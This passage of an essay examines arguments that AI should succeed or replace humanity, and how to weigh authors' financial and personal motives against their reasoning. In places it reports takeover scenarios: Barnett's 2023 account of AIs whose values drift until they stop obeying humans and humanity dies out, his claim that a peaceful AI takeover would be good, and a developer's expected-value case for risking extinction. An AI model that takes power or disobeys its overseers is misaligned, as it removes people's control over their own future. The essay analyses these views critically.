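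These explanations are mostly about why an idea sounds attractive and spreads. Laine says they aren't arguments, and that having a history doesn't discredit an idea. His evidence is observation and personal experience, which is reasonable for an essay about atmosphere but doesn't separate successionists from anyone else. Moravec, a successionist, worked in Pittsburgh, while many of the people most worried about AI live around San Francisco and see the same streets as the successionists there. Laine says he feels the pull of neo-Pythagoreanism, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the best-known person warning of AI catastrophe, responds to it by wanting to master the universe's rules until he ascends to godhood. If successionists, Yudkowsky and Laine all share this feeling, it doesn't explain much about why any of them reached their conclusions.

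Laine works at Thinking Machines, an AI company, so he is also an awkward case for anyone who thinks money determines what people say about AI.

Laine is less careful near the end of his essay, where he borrows an idea from an anonymous account on X. He restates the case for replacement so that it reads like a sexual fantasy, in which the successionist longs for a superior rival to father the next generation in his place. He is accusing successionists of enjoying submission, but his only evidence is the resemblance to a fantasy, which comes from his own rewording.

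### Loneliness and faith

The philosopher Shannon Vallor has a more sympathetic explanation. In the interview *What's driving transhumanism to become more popular these days?* (2026), she says that people are busier, lonelier and less certain of the future than ever, and so find it hard to have faith in one another. She thinks giving up on humanity is a symptom of this, though its supporters present it as "a new, more enlightened frame of mind". They then tell anyone who recoils from the idea that their feelings are just a parochial attachment.

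This charge is also mainly about comfort. Someone disappointed by other people may find it soothing to think that people don't matter much. Vallor cites no evidence for the connection in the interview, and the invited guests at a Manhattan symposium don't seem especially isolated. A survey could easily check whether lonely people are more willing to see AI replace humanity.

Vallor explains why people make the accusation of speciesism, but she also answers it. She says humans were wrong to treat other living things as mere tools, because they forgot that they depend on a much larger living system and that their value is bound up with the value of everything else in it. She doesn't think they were wrong to believe that humans matter. Her answer fits a gorilla or a forest better than an AI, which needn't belong to that system. But Vallor doesn't object to sharing the planet with artificial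 minds if anyone creates them. She objects to companies that exploit people's excitement about such minds to make money from products that only imitate them.

The interviewer and Vallor also compare transhumanism to medieval Christianity. A peasant who expected to go to heaven had less reason to complain about his lord. In the same way, Vallor says, people who expect AI to bring infinite abundance may put up with bad conditions now.

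Sigal Samuel, writing in Vox, has better evidence for comparing successionism to religion, because she quotes a successionist who makes the comparison himself. Guillaume Verdon calls effective accelerationism a "meta-religion" about "having faith" in the universe's drive towards more intelligence. Samuel thinks that what humans should become is partly a spiritual question, that successionists offer a spiritual answer, and that people who find it repulsive need an answer of their own.

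Verdon's words show that he gets some of what believers get from a religion, but they don't show that he holds his view for that reason, or that Sutton or Barnett feels the same way. Samuel is also open about a religious source for her view. She grew up with a Jewish teaching that everyone should carry two slips of paper, one saying "I am but dust and ashes" and the other "The world was created for me". She thinks people in AI have forgotten the second. She then argues that value is always value *to* someone and that "we're valuable to us". Readers can assess that argument without knowing about her upbringing. A successionist would answer that a conscious AI's life could be valuable to the AI.

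Samuel also examines the financial and political interests of Verdon's supporters. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company, which is trying to build very efficient computers. Another of Verdon's investors, Balaji Srinivasan, promotes "network states" that would be independent of existing governments. Verdon and some of his admirers therefore stand to gain if people accept his philosophy, but this doesn't show whether the philosophy attracted the investors or their investment shaped it.

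### The founders of Mechanize

Kulveit made a more personal accusation after Barnett and the other founders of Mechanize published their essay comparing humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. He called the essay an example of what happens when smart people do evil things and their minds supply "smart justifications why they are the heroes". He guessed that people who stake their careers, fortune and status on making human labour worthless will try very hard not to see that they have a choice.

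A commenter replied that the founders had held similar views well before they started the company. If so, they can't have adopted those views to justify running it.

Kulveit then pointed to a 2023 comment in which Barnett described how he thought AI was most likely to go badly. AIs gradually take over almost all work, and people retire and let them run everything. At first the AIs are happy to serve, but their values drift, they decide to stop listening to humans, and humanity loses its power or dies out. Barnett called this "somewhat likely" and "very bad", and wasn't sure what to do about it. He saw some hope in asking AIs to forecast the danger and suggest ways to avoid it, which was the main reason he put the chance below 50%. Kulveit said that by 2025 Barnett had forgotten his own arguments against inevitability and had gone from dreading this future to wanting to speed it up.

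Barnett answered that his views had changed, but by less than Kulveit inferred. He quoted another of his comments from 2023, in which he wrote that "a peaceful AI takeover would be good". He explained that he had used "disempowerment" carelessly. He has always objected to AIs seizing power by force, but thinks it would probably be fine for humans to hand power over through law and trade.

The second comment is strong evidence because Barnett wrote it before he had a company to defend. But his explanation doesn't completely fit the first comment. The future he called very bad began with people willingly giving up power, involved no major deception, and went wrong only when the AIs stopped obeying. That is neither a violent coup nor a lawful transfer. It also shows how a peaceful handover could end in extinction, which he now considers unlikely.

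Kulveit's charge of forgetfulness is weaker, because the forecasts in the two texts are about different things. In 2023 Barnett estimated the chance that humans would lose control or die out after AI had automated the economy. In 2025 he and his colleagues argued that the automation is inevitable. Someone can be sure that AI will do every job and still think that humans can avoid losing control or dying out.

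Kulveit also suspected that the founders were hiding something. He said their essay sounded like public relations, and that as far as he understood, at least one of them believes AIs matter morally simply because they have goals, and doesn't much mind if humans disappear. This charge of insincerity is hard to reconcile with the charge of motivated reasoning, because a founder whose philosophy already made succession acceptable wouldn't need to invent a justification for his work. Barnett, at least, was open when asked how people would live in a fully automated economy. He expected them to rely on investments, welfare, charity, their families and a few jobs in which customers prefer a human, such as childcare.

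Another commenter noted that most of the founders' essay argues that full automation is inevitable, and only the last part argues that it is good. The commenter would expect this from people who thought full automation was bad and needed an excuse. Someone else replied that the length of each part is almost no evidence of what the writers believe. The reply is right, because writers spend longest on whatever they expect readers to doubt, and few readers need persuading that cures for diseases are good.

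Kulveit faced the same charge. He had written that humanity seems to be getting better at acting deliberately as a whole, and that an "intentional civilization" could choose which technologies to develop. A critic called this trend "entirely wishful thinking" and said that even if it were real, it would take 100 to 500 years to help with a problem expected in 10 to 50.

### Who profits from which belief

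The argument about money also came up on a forum for effective altruists, after the founders of Mechanize wrote an essay criticising a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. One commenter, Nick Laing, found the essay's arguments reasonable but said he could hardly read them in good faith, because the company's long-term goal is to automate "all valuable work in the economy". He would have taken the same arguments more seriously from researchers or philosophers who weren't running such a company.

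Another commenter made the same kind of accusation against Yudkowsky and Soares, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns about AI. The commenter said that MIRI paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, that donors would stop giving if the two announced that the risk was low, and that their skills would be of little use elsewhere. Yudkowsky joined the discussion to correct a claim about a donation, but didn't dispute the salary. The commenter only wanted to show how easily people can make this accusation against either side, and didn't think that money had shaped anyone's beliefs.

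How much income a person would lose by changing their mind matters more than the size of their salary. Thomas, a former MIRI intern, pointed out that OpenAI was offering researchers who prepare for dangerous AI a starting salary of $310,000 to $460,000, plus perhaps another $500,000 in shares. Soares, a former software engineer at Microsoft and Google, could probably earn more by returning to industry. Even Barnett, whose essay attacked Yudkowsky's book, guessed that Yudkowsky could find other work for $600,000 without much trouble.

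Thomas thought Barnett would probably become a billionaire if Mechanize succeeded, and Barnett agreed that he could profit from his views far more than Yudkowsky could. But a small chance of a fortune may be less tempting than it sounds. One commenter assumed that well-being rises with the logarithm of spending, so that every doubling adds the same amount. Doubling someone's spending for certain then adds ln 2, or about 0.69, while a 1% chance of multiplying it by 100 adds 0.01 × ln 100, or about 0.05, a fifteenth as much. On this assumption, a dependable high salary could be a stronger motive than a founder's shares, although founders may not feel the way most people do about long odds.

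Barnett defended himself mainly by pointing to his record. He had argued against pausing AI since at least 2023, in hundreds of comments and posts, and had no plans for a company until shortly before he helped found one. If he had wanted money, he said, he could have kept quiet, or started a company that did the same work but called itself safe. A commenter replied that this answers a charge of lying but not one of motivated reasoning, because people who are deceiving themselves will often give up a lot to keep thinking well of themselves.

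The same kind of evidence also counts in Yudkowsky's favor. According to the commenter who brought up the salaries, his main views date from around 2005, and Yudkowsky says that for years he earned very little. He also says he once received a gift of cryptocurrency, separate from his salary, partly so that he would feel free to change his mind. He has changed MIRI's direction twice. In 2001 he told his main backer, who was paying him to build advanced AI as fast as possible, that it might be necessary to make the AI safe. In the early 2020s he announced that safety research wouldn't succeed in time, and MIRI turned to warning the public. He infers from this that he could change course again and keep his job.

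The first change is impressive because it put his funding at risk. But both times he became more worried about AI, so we learn little about what MIRI's donors would do if he became less worried, which is what the accusation is about.

The charge about money has the best evidence of any in this dispute, in that the jobs and financial stakes are real. It does not explain how Barnett or Yudkowsky first came to their views, but money could still make it harder for either to give them up.

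Barnett thinks people exaggerate how much money influences beliefs, and that friends and colleagues matter far more. His example is billionaires who campaign for higher taxes. If he's right, his disagreement with so many effective altruists counts in his favour, since he had spent years arguing with them in their own forums, though he now has colleagues who agree with him.

People have also accused AI safety advocates of serving the AI companies, on the theory that talk of doom attracts investment by making AI sound powerful. The commenter who had brought up the salaries thought it silly to call this a deliberate lie, but believed that people prefer to talk about doom because it sounds serious and intelligent, while talk of utopia sounds naive. As evidence, the commenter claimed that hardly anybody who expects powerful AI soon describes the wonderful future it might bring. That isn't so,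 since Amodei has written hopefully about longer lives, and Mechanize's founders promise enormous wealth and an end to many diseases.

Kulveit joined the exchange to say that an endorsement from Yudkowsky and Soares would be worth billions of dollars to an AI company. Others called this claim close to nonsense, and somebody offered to bet $10,000 on a version of it. A moderator eventually told Kulveit that he had broken the forum's rules on insults. Partway through, one participant noticed that only one comment so far had addressed what the founders' essay said.

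### The charge against people who prefer humans

Successionists usually accuse their opponents of speciesism. When Larry Page accused Elon Musk of it in 2015, Musk was happy to defend the value Page objected to, so there was no hidden motive for Page to expose. Nina Panickssery is also open about holding this value, as is the reader of Kulveit's essay who said that preventing humanity's replacement mattered far more to them than understanding how ideas spread. Successionists' disagreement with such people is about whether the value is a good one.

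Shiller's version is closer to a charge of motivated reasoning. When he tells readers to set aside their bias towards their own species, he is warning that they may reject his argument because they dislike its conclusion. He gives this warning after stating his premises and replying to objections, which is the order Ngo recommends. The warning is fair, since few people could consider the end of humanity without some feeling about it. Jaquet's claim that speciesism grows out of our tendency to favour our own group gives the warning some support.

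But Shiller is human, like everyone who reads his paper. If being human made people unable to judge the question, he couldn't judge it either. If he put his bias aside by thinking carefully, his critics may have done so too. A bias that everyone shares also can't explain why some people accept his argument and others don't. Another feeling could also affect readers. Vallor and Kulveit both suggest that people enjoy thinking of themselves as more enlightened than their neighbours, and accepting Shiller's conclusion lets them do that.

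Barnett accuses effective altruists of speciesism and of hiding this value, perhaps even from themselves. If he is right, they are relying on an unstated premise that many of them would be embarrassed to admit.

This is an argument by elimination, and Barnett hasn't ruled out the other explanations. Rohin's reason is that we know some humans are utilitarians and don't know whether any AIs will be, which has nothing to do with species. Others doubt that AIs would be conscious. These reasons may be weak, but people often hold sincere beliefs for weak reasons. Barnett's explanation clearly doesn't fit Soares, who has no objection to alien successors as such.

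Barnett could test his suspicion by asking effective altruists how they would feel about friendly, conscious aliens inheriting the Earth. Anyone who would welcome the aliens must have some objection to AIs other than that they aren't human.

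## How to weigh an author's motives against the argument

People who accuse an author of motivated reasoning in this dispute often stop once they have found a motive. Readers still have to decide whether the argument is good and how much the motive should affect that decision. Ballantyne thinks we need principled methods for assessing bias in others and in ourselves. A sensible method examines the argument before the author's motives, because many steps in an argument are equally good whoever wrote them.

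### Write the argument out without the author's name

Suppose that Omar, who founded a company that sells AI companions, publishes an essay saying that the companions should get the electricity people now use. A reader could write out his argument like this:

1. The companions feel pleasure.
2. Each companion uses a hundredth as much energy as a person.
3. Energy should go to whoever gets the most pleasure from it.
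4. So energy should go to the companions and not to people.

Omar's argument is missing a premise about how much pleasure the companions feel. If a companion feels only a thousandth as much pleasure as a person, a unit of energy produces ten times as much pleasure when a person uses it. A reader can notice this gap by writing the argument out, without knowing what Omar does for a living.

Leaving out the author's name helps because it is hard to disregard what we know about a speaker. Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that unconscious biases can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who know it is irrelevant. Courts have a similar problem when a judge tells jurors to ignore a witness's bad character. Bhatia and Oaksford (2015) ask in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem* whether jurors' beliefs change anyway. A reader who knows that Omar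 wrote the essay can't forget it, but she can imagine that one of his critics wrote it. If the premise about energy then seems more reasonable, her earlier doubt was a reaction to Omar.

Readers may have motives too, and may state a weak version of an argument they dislike. The best safeguard is to ask the author, or someone who agrees with the author, whether their version is fair. In the discussion of *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett asked Ryan to pick the most important consideration Barnett had missed and state it "in the form of an argument". Barnett also summarised his own position in three points. Ryan then said he had read the essay as claiming that most value would be a by-product of ordinary consumption, and that perhaps Barnett didn't believe this. They still disagreed, but had a better idea of what they disagreed about.

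### Separate what you can check from what you take on trust

The next task is to mark which steps the reader can check and which rest on the author's judgment. She can measure the companions' energy use with a meter, or have an engineer with no stake in the company do it. But she has to take Omar's word that the companions feel pleasure, because he bases that belief on his impressions from years of working with them and on some tests that his company hasn't published.

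She can't measure whether energy should go to whoever enjoys it most, but she can test the principle on other cases without relying on Omar's opinion. It implies that a city should cut off a hospital's electricity to supply a nightclub if the dancers would get more pleasure from it than the patients. If she rejects the principle for this reason, her reason doesn't depend on Omar's motives. If she still finds the principle obvious, she should ask whether she has a motive of her own, such as fondness for an AI companion.

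Omar's motives are a reason to doubt only the steps in his argument that rest on his judgment. His claims about what his product feels deserve less trust because he sells it, but that is no reason to doubt the meter readings.

### How large the discount should be

In *Argument Content and Argument Source*, Hahn, Harris and Corner observe that traditional ways of evaluating arguments don't consider how reliable the source is. They use a Bayesian approach, which can account for reliability by estimating how much more likely someone would be to endorse a claim if it were true than if it were false.

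Suppose the reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the companions feel pleasure. She then hears that somebody who has studied them says they do. With invented numbers, it matters a lot who that is:

| Who endorses the claim | Chance of endorsing it if true | Chance of endorsing it if false | Reader's confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neuroscientist with no stake | 0.6 | 0.2 | 43% |
| Omar | 0.9 | 0.8 | 22% |

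These figures come from imagining 100 claims like this one, 20 true and 80 false. The neuroscientist endorses 12 of the true claims and 16 of the false ones, so a claim she endorses has a 12 in 28 chance of being true, or about 43%. Omar endorses 18 of the true claims and 64 of the false ones, which gives 18 in 82, or about 22%.

Omar's endorsement is very weak evidence for the claim because he would probably have given it even if the claim were false. But his bias doesn't make the claim false, so the reader has no reason to lower her probability below the 20% she started with.

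The difference also affects how strongly the argument supports his conclusion. Suppose the reader is 90% sure of each of the other three premises, including the missing one, assuming the earlier ones are true. The chance that all four are true is then about 31% if she heard about the pleasure from the neuroscientist and 16% if she heard about it from Omar.

More endorsements from people like Omar would help a little. If they reached their opinions independently, nine or ten of them would have the same effect as one neuroscientist. But Omar's colleagues talk to one another, so ten of them may add hardly anything to what he said.

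The reader often won't know whether an endorser is motivated. If she thinks a stranger is equally likely to be like Omar or like the neuroscientist, the stranger's endorsement should raise her confidence to about 27%. An unproven suspicion therefore justifies some discount, but a smaller one than a proven motive would.

A motivated person can be very informative when he says something against his own interests. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Omar would announce that his companions feel nothing if this were true, and a 1% chance if it were false. His announcement should then lower a reader's confidence that they feel pleasure from 20% to about 2%. So it makes sense to read an interested author's concessions more closely than his conclusions.

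### Look for what the author left out

These calculations apply when the reader relies on Omar's word. If he publishes an experiment that others can repeat, she can judge the experiment instead. Suppose the experiment gives a positive result 60% of the time if the companions feel pleasure and 20% of the time if they don't. One positive result should raise her confidence from 20% to 43%, just as the neuroscientist's endorsement did.

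But Omar might have run the experiment four times and reported only a success. The chance of at least one positive result in four attempts is 97% if the companions feel pleasure and 59% if they don't. A reader who knew he had done this would raise her confidence only to about 29%, while a reader who didn't know would raise hers to 43%, even though Omar had told her nothing false.

Philosophical essays can mislead by describing only the cases in which a principle gives an attractive answer. Before reading the author's replies to objections, the reader can list the objections she would expect a fair essay to address, then check which are missing. For an argument that AI should succeed humanity, the list might include whether the AIs would be conscious, who would have to agree, and what would happen if the author were wrong.

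A biased opponent can still help with this, because he is motivated to find what the author missed. Ryan admitted that he "might be somewhat biased" against Barnett's essay, since he works on AI safety and may not want to believe that his efforts were wasted. But he still raised useful points that the essay omitted, including that people will reflect on their values and get advice from much smarter minds, that the richest people already devote much of their wealth to what they call altruism, and that the kind of beings people create may matter more than the number. Readers can judge each of these points without trusting Ryan.

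Omissions don't prove that an author is motivated. Barnett wrote that his essay was nothing like a complete survey, and no essay of that length could be one. Omissions are more suspicious if the missing points would all have helped the same side, or if the author leaves out a serious objection they have met before.

### Tests of motive

How much to discount an argument depends on how strongly its author wanted to reach the conclusion. People can try to find this out in several ways, each of which can go wrong.

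If someone defended a conclusion years before she could profit from it, the profit didn't cause her to adopt it. Barnett's opposition to an AI pause, for example, is older than his company. But an interest acquired later can still stop a person from changing her mind, and she may have had a different motive when she adopted the view, such as impressing her friends. We also usually know when people published a view, not when they came to hold it. Sutton's public support for succession dates from 2023, long after he began working on AI, but he may have held the view for decades.

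**Does the author accept unwelcome implications?** Someone reasoning towards a comfortable conclusion will tend to drop a principle when its implications become uncomfortable. Shiller accepts that his principle implies the end of wild animals as well as humans, which is some evidence that he didn't choose it just to get one result. But an implication that horrifies readers may not bother the author, and some philosophers enjoy shocking people. A very motivated author may also accept any consequence rather than give up the conclusion.

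The test is more revealing when accepting the implication would require something of the author. Ryan told Barnett that he would be very excited about a political campaign to give most resources to a carefully constructed AI successor if he shared Barnett's apparent views about how humans would use the universe. Someone who had adopted those views only to argue against a pause would probably find a reason to reject that implication. Barnett hopes to see AIs gain power through law and trade, so he accepts at least part of what Ryan thought his views implied.

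**Does the author's conduct match the stated values?** An executive might say that AIs should inherit the world because their feelings matter as much as ours, while her company deletes thousands of AIs a day without ever investigating whether they mind. We might reasonably doubt that she believes what she says, though she might answer that only future AIs will have feelings. Even if she is a hypocrite, AIs' feelings may matter, just as a doctor who smokes can be right that smoking is harmful. This test is better at detecting insincerity than motivated reasoning, because people who have deceived themselves often act on their beliefs, and may even invest their life savings in them.

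Writing down a test for motivated reasoning without names, before applying it to anyone, makes it easier to see whether the test also counts against the other side. For example, "Distrust people whose view makes them heroes" counts against people who warn about AI as well as people who welcome it. A test that counts equally against both sides can't help anyone choose between them. But motives of the same kind can differ in strength. A person who would lose her home if she changed her mind has a stronger motive than one who would have an awkward conversation with a colleague.

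**Does the author say what would change his mind?** In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) says he would accept a one-year delay that made human extinction ten percentage points less likely, but not a ten-year delay that made it one point less likely. This counts in his favor, because someone determined to oppose every delay would avoid naming one he would accept.

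But both of Barnett's examples are easy. With a world population of 8 billion, a one-year delay that reduced the risk by ten points would save 800 million lives on average, and about 62 million people die in a year. A ten-year delay that reduced it by one point would save 80 million, and about 620 million die in ten years. A harder case would be a one-year delay that reduced the risk by one point. It would save 80 million lives on average and lose at most about 62 million, if AI could have prevented every death that year. Someone who counted only lives would have to accept the delay. Barnett also counts prosperity, so he could consistently refuse, but we would learn more about his view from his answer than from the two examples.

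### The reversal test

People who want to keep a human future may simply prefer whatever already exists. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) propose a way to look for *status quo bias*, which they define as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the current state of affairs.

In one experiment that Bostrom and Ord describe, researchers gave students either a mug or a large chocolate bar, then offered to swap. About 90% kept what they had. The researchers had handed out the gifts at random, so about half of the students should have preferred the other one. Bostrom and Ord accept that the students may have become attached to their gifts, which needn't be a mistake. Attachment seems less likely to explain the results of a survey of electricity customers in California. Among customers with very reliable service, 60.2% preferred what they had, and only 5.7% chose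 the cheaper, less reliable service that another group was getting. In that other group, 58.3% preferred their own service, and only 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

The reversal test is for people who think increasing some quantity would be bad. They should ask whether reducing it would also be bad. If they say yes, they need to explain why the present amount is better than a little more or a little less. Very few of the many possible amounts can be the best, so it would be a coincidence if we already had one of those. Bostrom and Ord's main example is intelligence. Many people think making everyone cleverer would have bad results, but hardly any of them want to make everyone less clever.

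People can sometimes give a good reason for keeping things as they are. Evolution has probably made the human heart about the right size for the human body. The United States might be better off with metric units and still be right to avoid the cost of switching. A change might risk a large loss for a small gain. And someone with a person-affecting view may see no reason to create people whose lives would be better than ours. Bostrom and Ord don't think any of these reasons defeats the case for greater intelligence, but they agree there would be little point in making everyone four inches taller.

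Bostrom and Ord also describe a *double reversal test*. Suppose that a poison in the water is about to cause mild brain damage, and that doctors can cancel it out with a treatment that permanently increases intelligence. Most people would want the treatment. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so everyone will become cleverer than they were before the poisoning. Nobody would put more poison in the water to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the treatment would probably have been good even without the poison.

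We could try a similar thought experiment with a handover to AI. Suppose a disease damages the judgment of every government official, and AIs take over enough decisions to keep the government as good as it was. Once the officials recover, keeping the AIs would make the government better than it was before the disease. Some people would still remove the AIs. This needn't be bias, since they may value who governs as well as how good the decisions are.

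### What the reversal test shows about AI successors

The original test is hard to apply to replacement because it isn't clear which quantity would change. If the quantity is the happiness of the Earth's inhabitants, many opponents of AI successors pass, since they would be glad if future people were happier than we are. They object to a change in who the inhabitants are. If the quantity is the share of moral patients who are AIs, that share may now be zero, in which case nobody can reduce it. Bostrom and Ord also say their test gives less definite results for very large changes, and replacement would be enormous. They designed the test to assess consequences, so it doesn't fully address objections about rights or consent.

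The test works better for handover because handover comes in degrees. Someone who opposes letting AIs make more decisions can ask whether AIs should make fewer than they do now. Perhaps banks should stop using AI to detect fraud, or hospitals should stop using it to read scans. If she would take back some of these decisions, she isn't just defending the present arrangement. Otherwise, she needs to explain why the present amount is right. One good explanation is that people can still take back the decisions they have delegated so far, but might not be able to take back the next ones.

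A variation of the test swaps who is there first. Suppose happy AIs already inhabit the Earth, and somebody suggests that they stop making new AIs so that humans, who would be less happy, can eventually have the planet. Shiller's principles would favour the AIs here too, so he passes the test. But many people would reject both this proposal and the one in which humans make way for happier AIs, so they seem to favour whoever is there already.

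Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argues that a preference for the status quo can be fully rational. When Coca-Cola replaced its original drink in 1985 with a sweeter one that had done better in blind tastings, customers objected to losing the old drink, not to the taste of the new one. Nebel discusses the theory that it is rational to be biased towards valuable things that already exist. The philosopher G. A. Cohen also thought it would be wrong to casually destroy something valuable to create something slightly better. This gives people a reason to keep humanity even if humans aren't the best possible beings. But the bias is limited, so a very much better successor might still outweigh it.

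Nebel treats failing the reversal test as fallible evidence of an irrational bias, because a person can fail it without having status quo bias, or have the bias and still pass. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than its inventors thought, and that they overlooked one way of meeting its burden of proof.

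Successionists could have the opposite bias, a preference for whatever is new. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that critics could accuse supporters of human enhancement of this. Swapping the starting points can also reveal this bias. If someone wants AIs to replace humans, but would want humans to replace AIs if the AIs had been here first, he prefers change itself.

### Shiller, Barnett, Sutton and Panickssery

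Shiller relies most on the Future Beneficence Principle. He says almost nothing about his own values, but he calls other people's fear of being unable to control smarter machines "selfish". His argument doesn't depend on that word, so a reader can ignore it. She should discount his assumption that engineers will find it easy to leave human vices out of artificial beings, because he takes it for granted and is a philosopher, not an engineer. But she can fully inspect his step from a duty not to harm future generations to a duty to benefit them, and he offers readers three ways to reject his conclusion. This leaves the conditional claim that if people can build such beings, and if the principle is true, humanity has a strong reason to make way for them. The reader can also ignore his closing remark that humans need only have "the grace to step out of the way", which makes refusing sound like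 bad manners.

**Barnett** has made two arguments from different premises. In 2024 he relied on the lack of evidence that an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one, and openly connected his sympathy for unaligned AIs with his utilitarian leanings and his "very large moral circle". In 2026 he relied mainly on the benefits of AI to people alive now, and described his own inclination as a "presumption of liberty". Readers can check his point that an AI catastrophe differs from an asteroid strike because the AIs would still be there. But his company would suffer from a delay, so readers should discount his conclusions that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would hardly reduce the risk, to the extent that these rest on his own assessment after several years of study.

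Barnett also supports those conclusions with a historical argument that a reader can check. He says aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed the problems they found. This is true, but many people survived each accident and could fix what had gone wrong. If the first serious AI accident killed everyone, nobody could learn from it. A commenter also pointed out that people find it harder to adapt when a technology changes quickly, so Barnett's argument may be a reason not to accelerate. After a reader discounts for his motives, he still has a strong case that delay does real harm, but a much weaker one that it has no real benefits.

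Sutton's argument assumes that the most intelligent beings will end up with the power, and he told Patel that all four of its steps seem "clear and sure to happen". His opinion about whether researchers will work out how intelligence functions deserves some weight, since he won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for his work on machine learning. But he has also spent his career on this problem and calls solving it "a great success for science", so he would naturally like to think it will be solved and that the result will be good. His expertise doesn't extend to who will hold power in a society with superintelligence.

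Sutton is frank about why he welcomes succession, and says that a lot depends on "how you feel about change". A reader who discounts for his motives is left with an expert's forecast that superintelligence is coming, an uncertain forecast about power, and a report of how Sutton feels. None of these is a reason for someone who feels differently about change to share his enthusiasm.

Panickssery's argument depends on the premise that she needs no justification for preferring her own kind. She states this preference openly, so a critic has no hidden motive to expose, and readers can ask themselves whether they share the preference. Some of her other claims deserve less weight. She says that a large part of the AI safety community endorses replacing humanity with a sufficiently advanced and aligned AI, but someone alarmed by a view may overestimate how common it is. She also calls biological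 evolution a reliable process of improvement, although evolution selects for reproduction, not for good lives.

Her concessions are more informative. She thinks the risk of extinction from AI is low, which makes her subject less urgent. She agrees that if extinction were nearly inevitable, it would be worth trying to build a worthy successor. And she is unsure whether she would object to editing herself, one gene at a time, into her own remote descendant. Her remaining argument gives people a good reason to oppose replacement only if they share her preference.

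### When motives matter in themselves

So far, an author's motives have mattered only as evidence about whether to believe what he says. They matter in another way when he asks for trust or power. If a man argues that a charity should have a treasurer, his motives don't affect whether he is right. But if he then offers to be the treasurer, the members should find out whether he has gambling debts, and they may be wise to choose somebody else even if his argument is sound.

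The same is true of someone who asks to decide which AI is a worthy successor. Suppose a developer is a strict total utilitarian who thinks a future run by humans would be worth 100. If she launches her AI today, there is an 80% chance of that future and a 20% chance that the AI kills everyone and builds a happy civilisation worth 120. The expected value of launching is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 120, or 104. Waiting would be worth 100 if it removed the danger and had no downside. So the chance that everyone dies is her reason to launch today rather than wait. People can object to her controlling the launch without first refuting utilitarianism.

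AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) says that a large fraction of people involved in AI development are utilitarians or lean heavily that way, and warns that they might risk human extinction for the sake of a cosmos full of blissful AIs. If so, their values matter to everyone, because they can act on them. But the label "utilitarian" is a poor guide to what a particular person would do. Shiller thinks replacement would be good but rules out forcing it on anyone. Barnett has utilitarian leanings but says he doesn't want an AI to replace him or anyone else by force. It would be more useful to ask developers what risk of killing everyone they would accept, and who they think should decide.

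Motives also matter when someone is already acting on a conclusion. Barnett says he hopes he is working to enable a voluntary and lawful transfer of power to AIs. Readers of his essays can just judge his arguments for this, but regulators, customers and the people whose jobs his company wants to automate also need to predict what the company will do, and his hopes are good evidence about that. They would want to know, for instance, whether he would stop if most people refused the transfer.

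People who want to stop AI are asking for power as well. A ban would need officials who could inspect laboratories and punish people who broke it, and Barnett is right that this involves coercion. An official who enjoyed that power, or whose job would disappear if AI turned out to be safe, might keep the ban too long. In both cases, depending on judging people's motives correctly would be risky. Independent inspectors, courts and a way to remove the people in charge give some protection even when voters have misjudged their motives.
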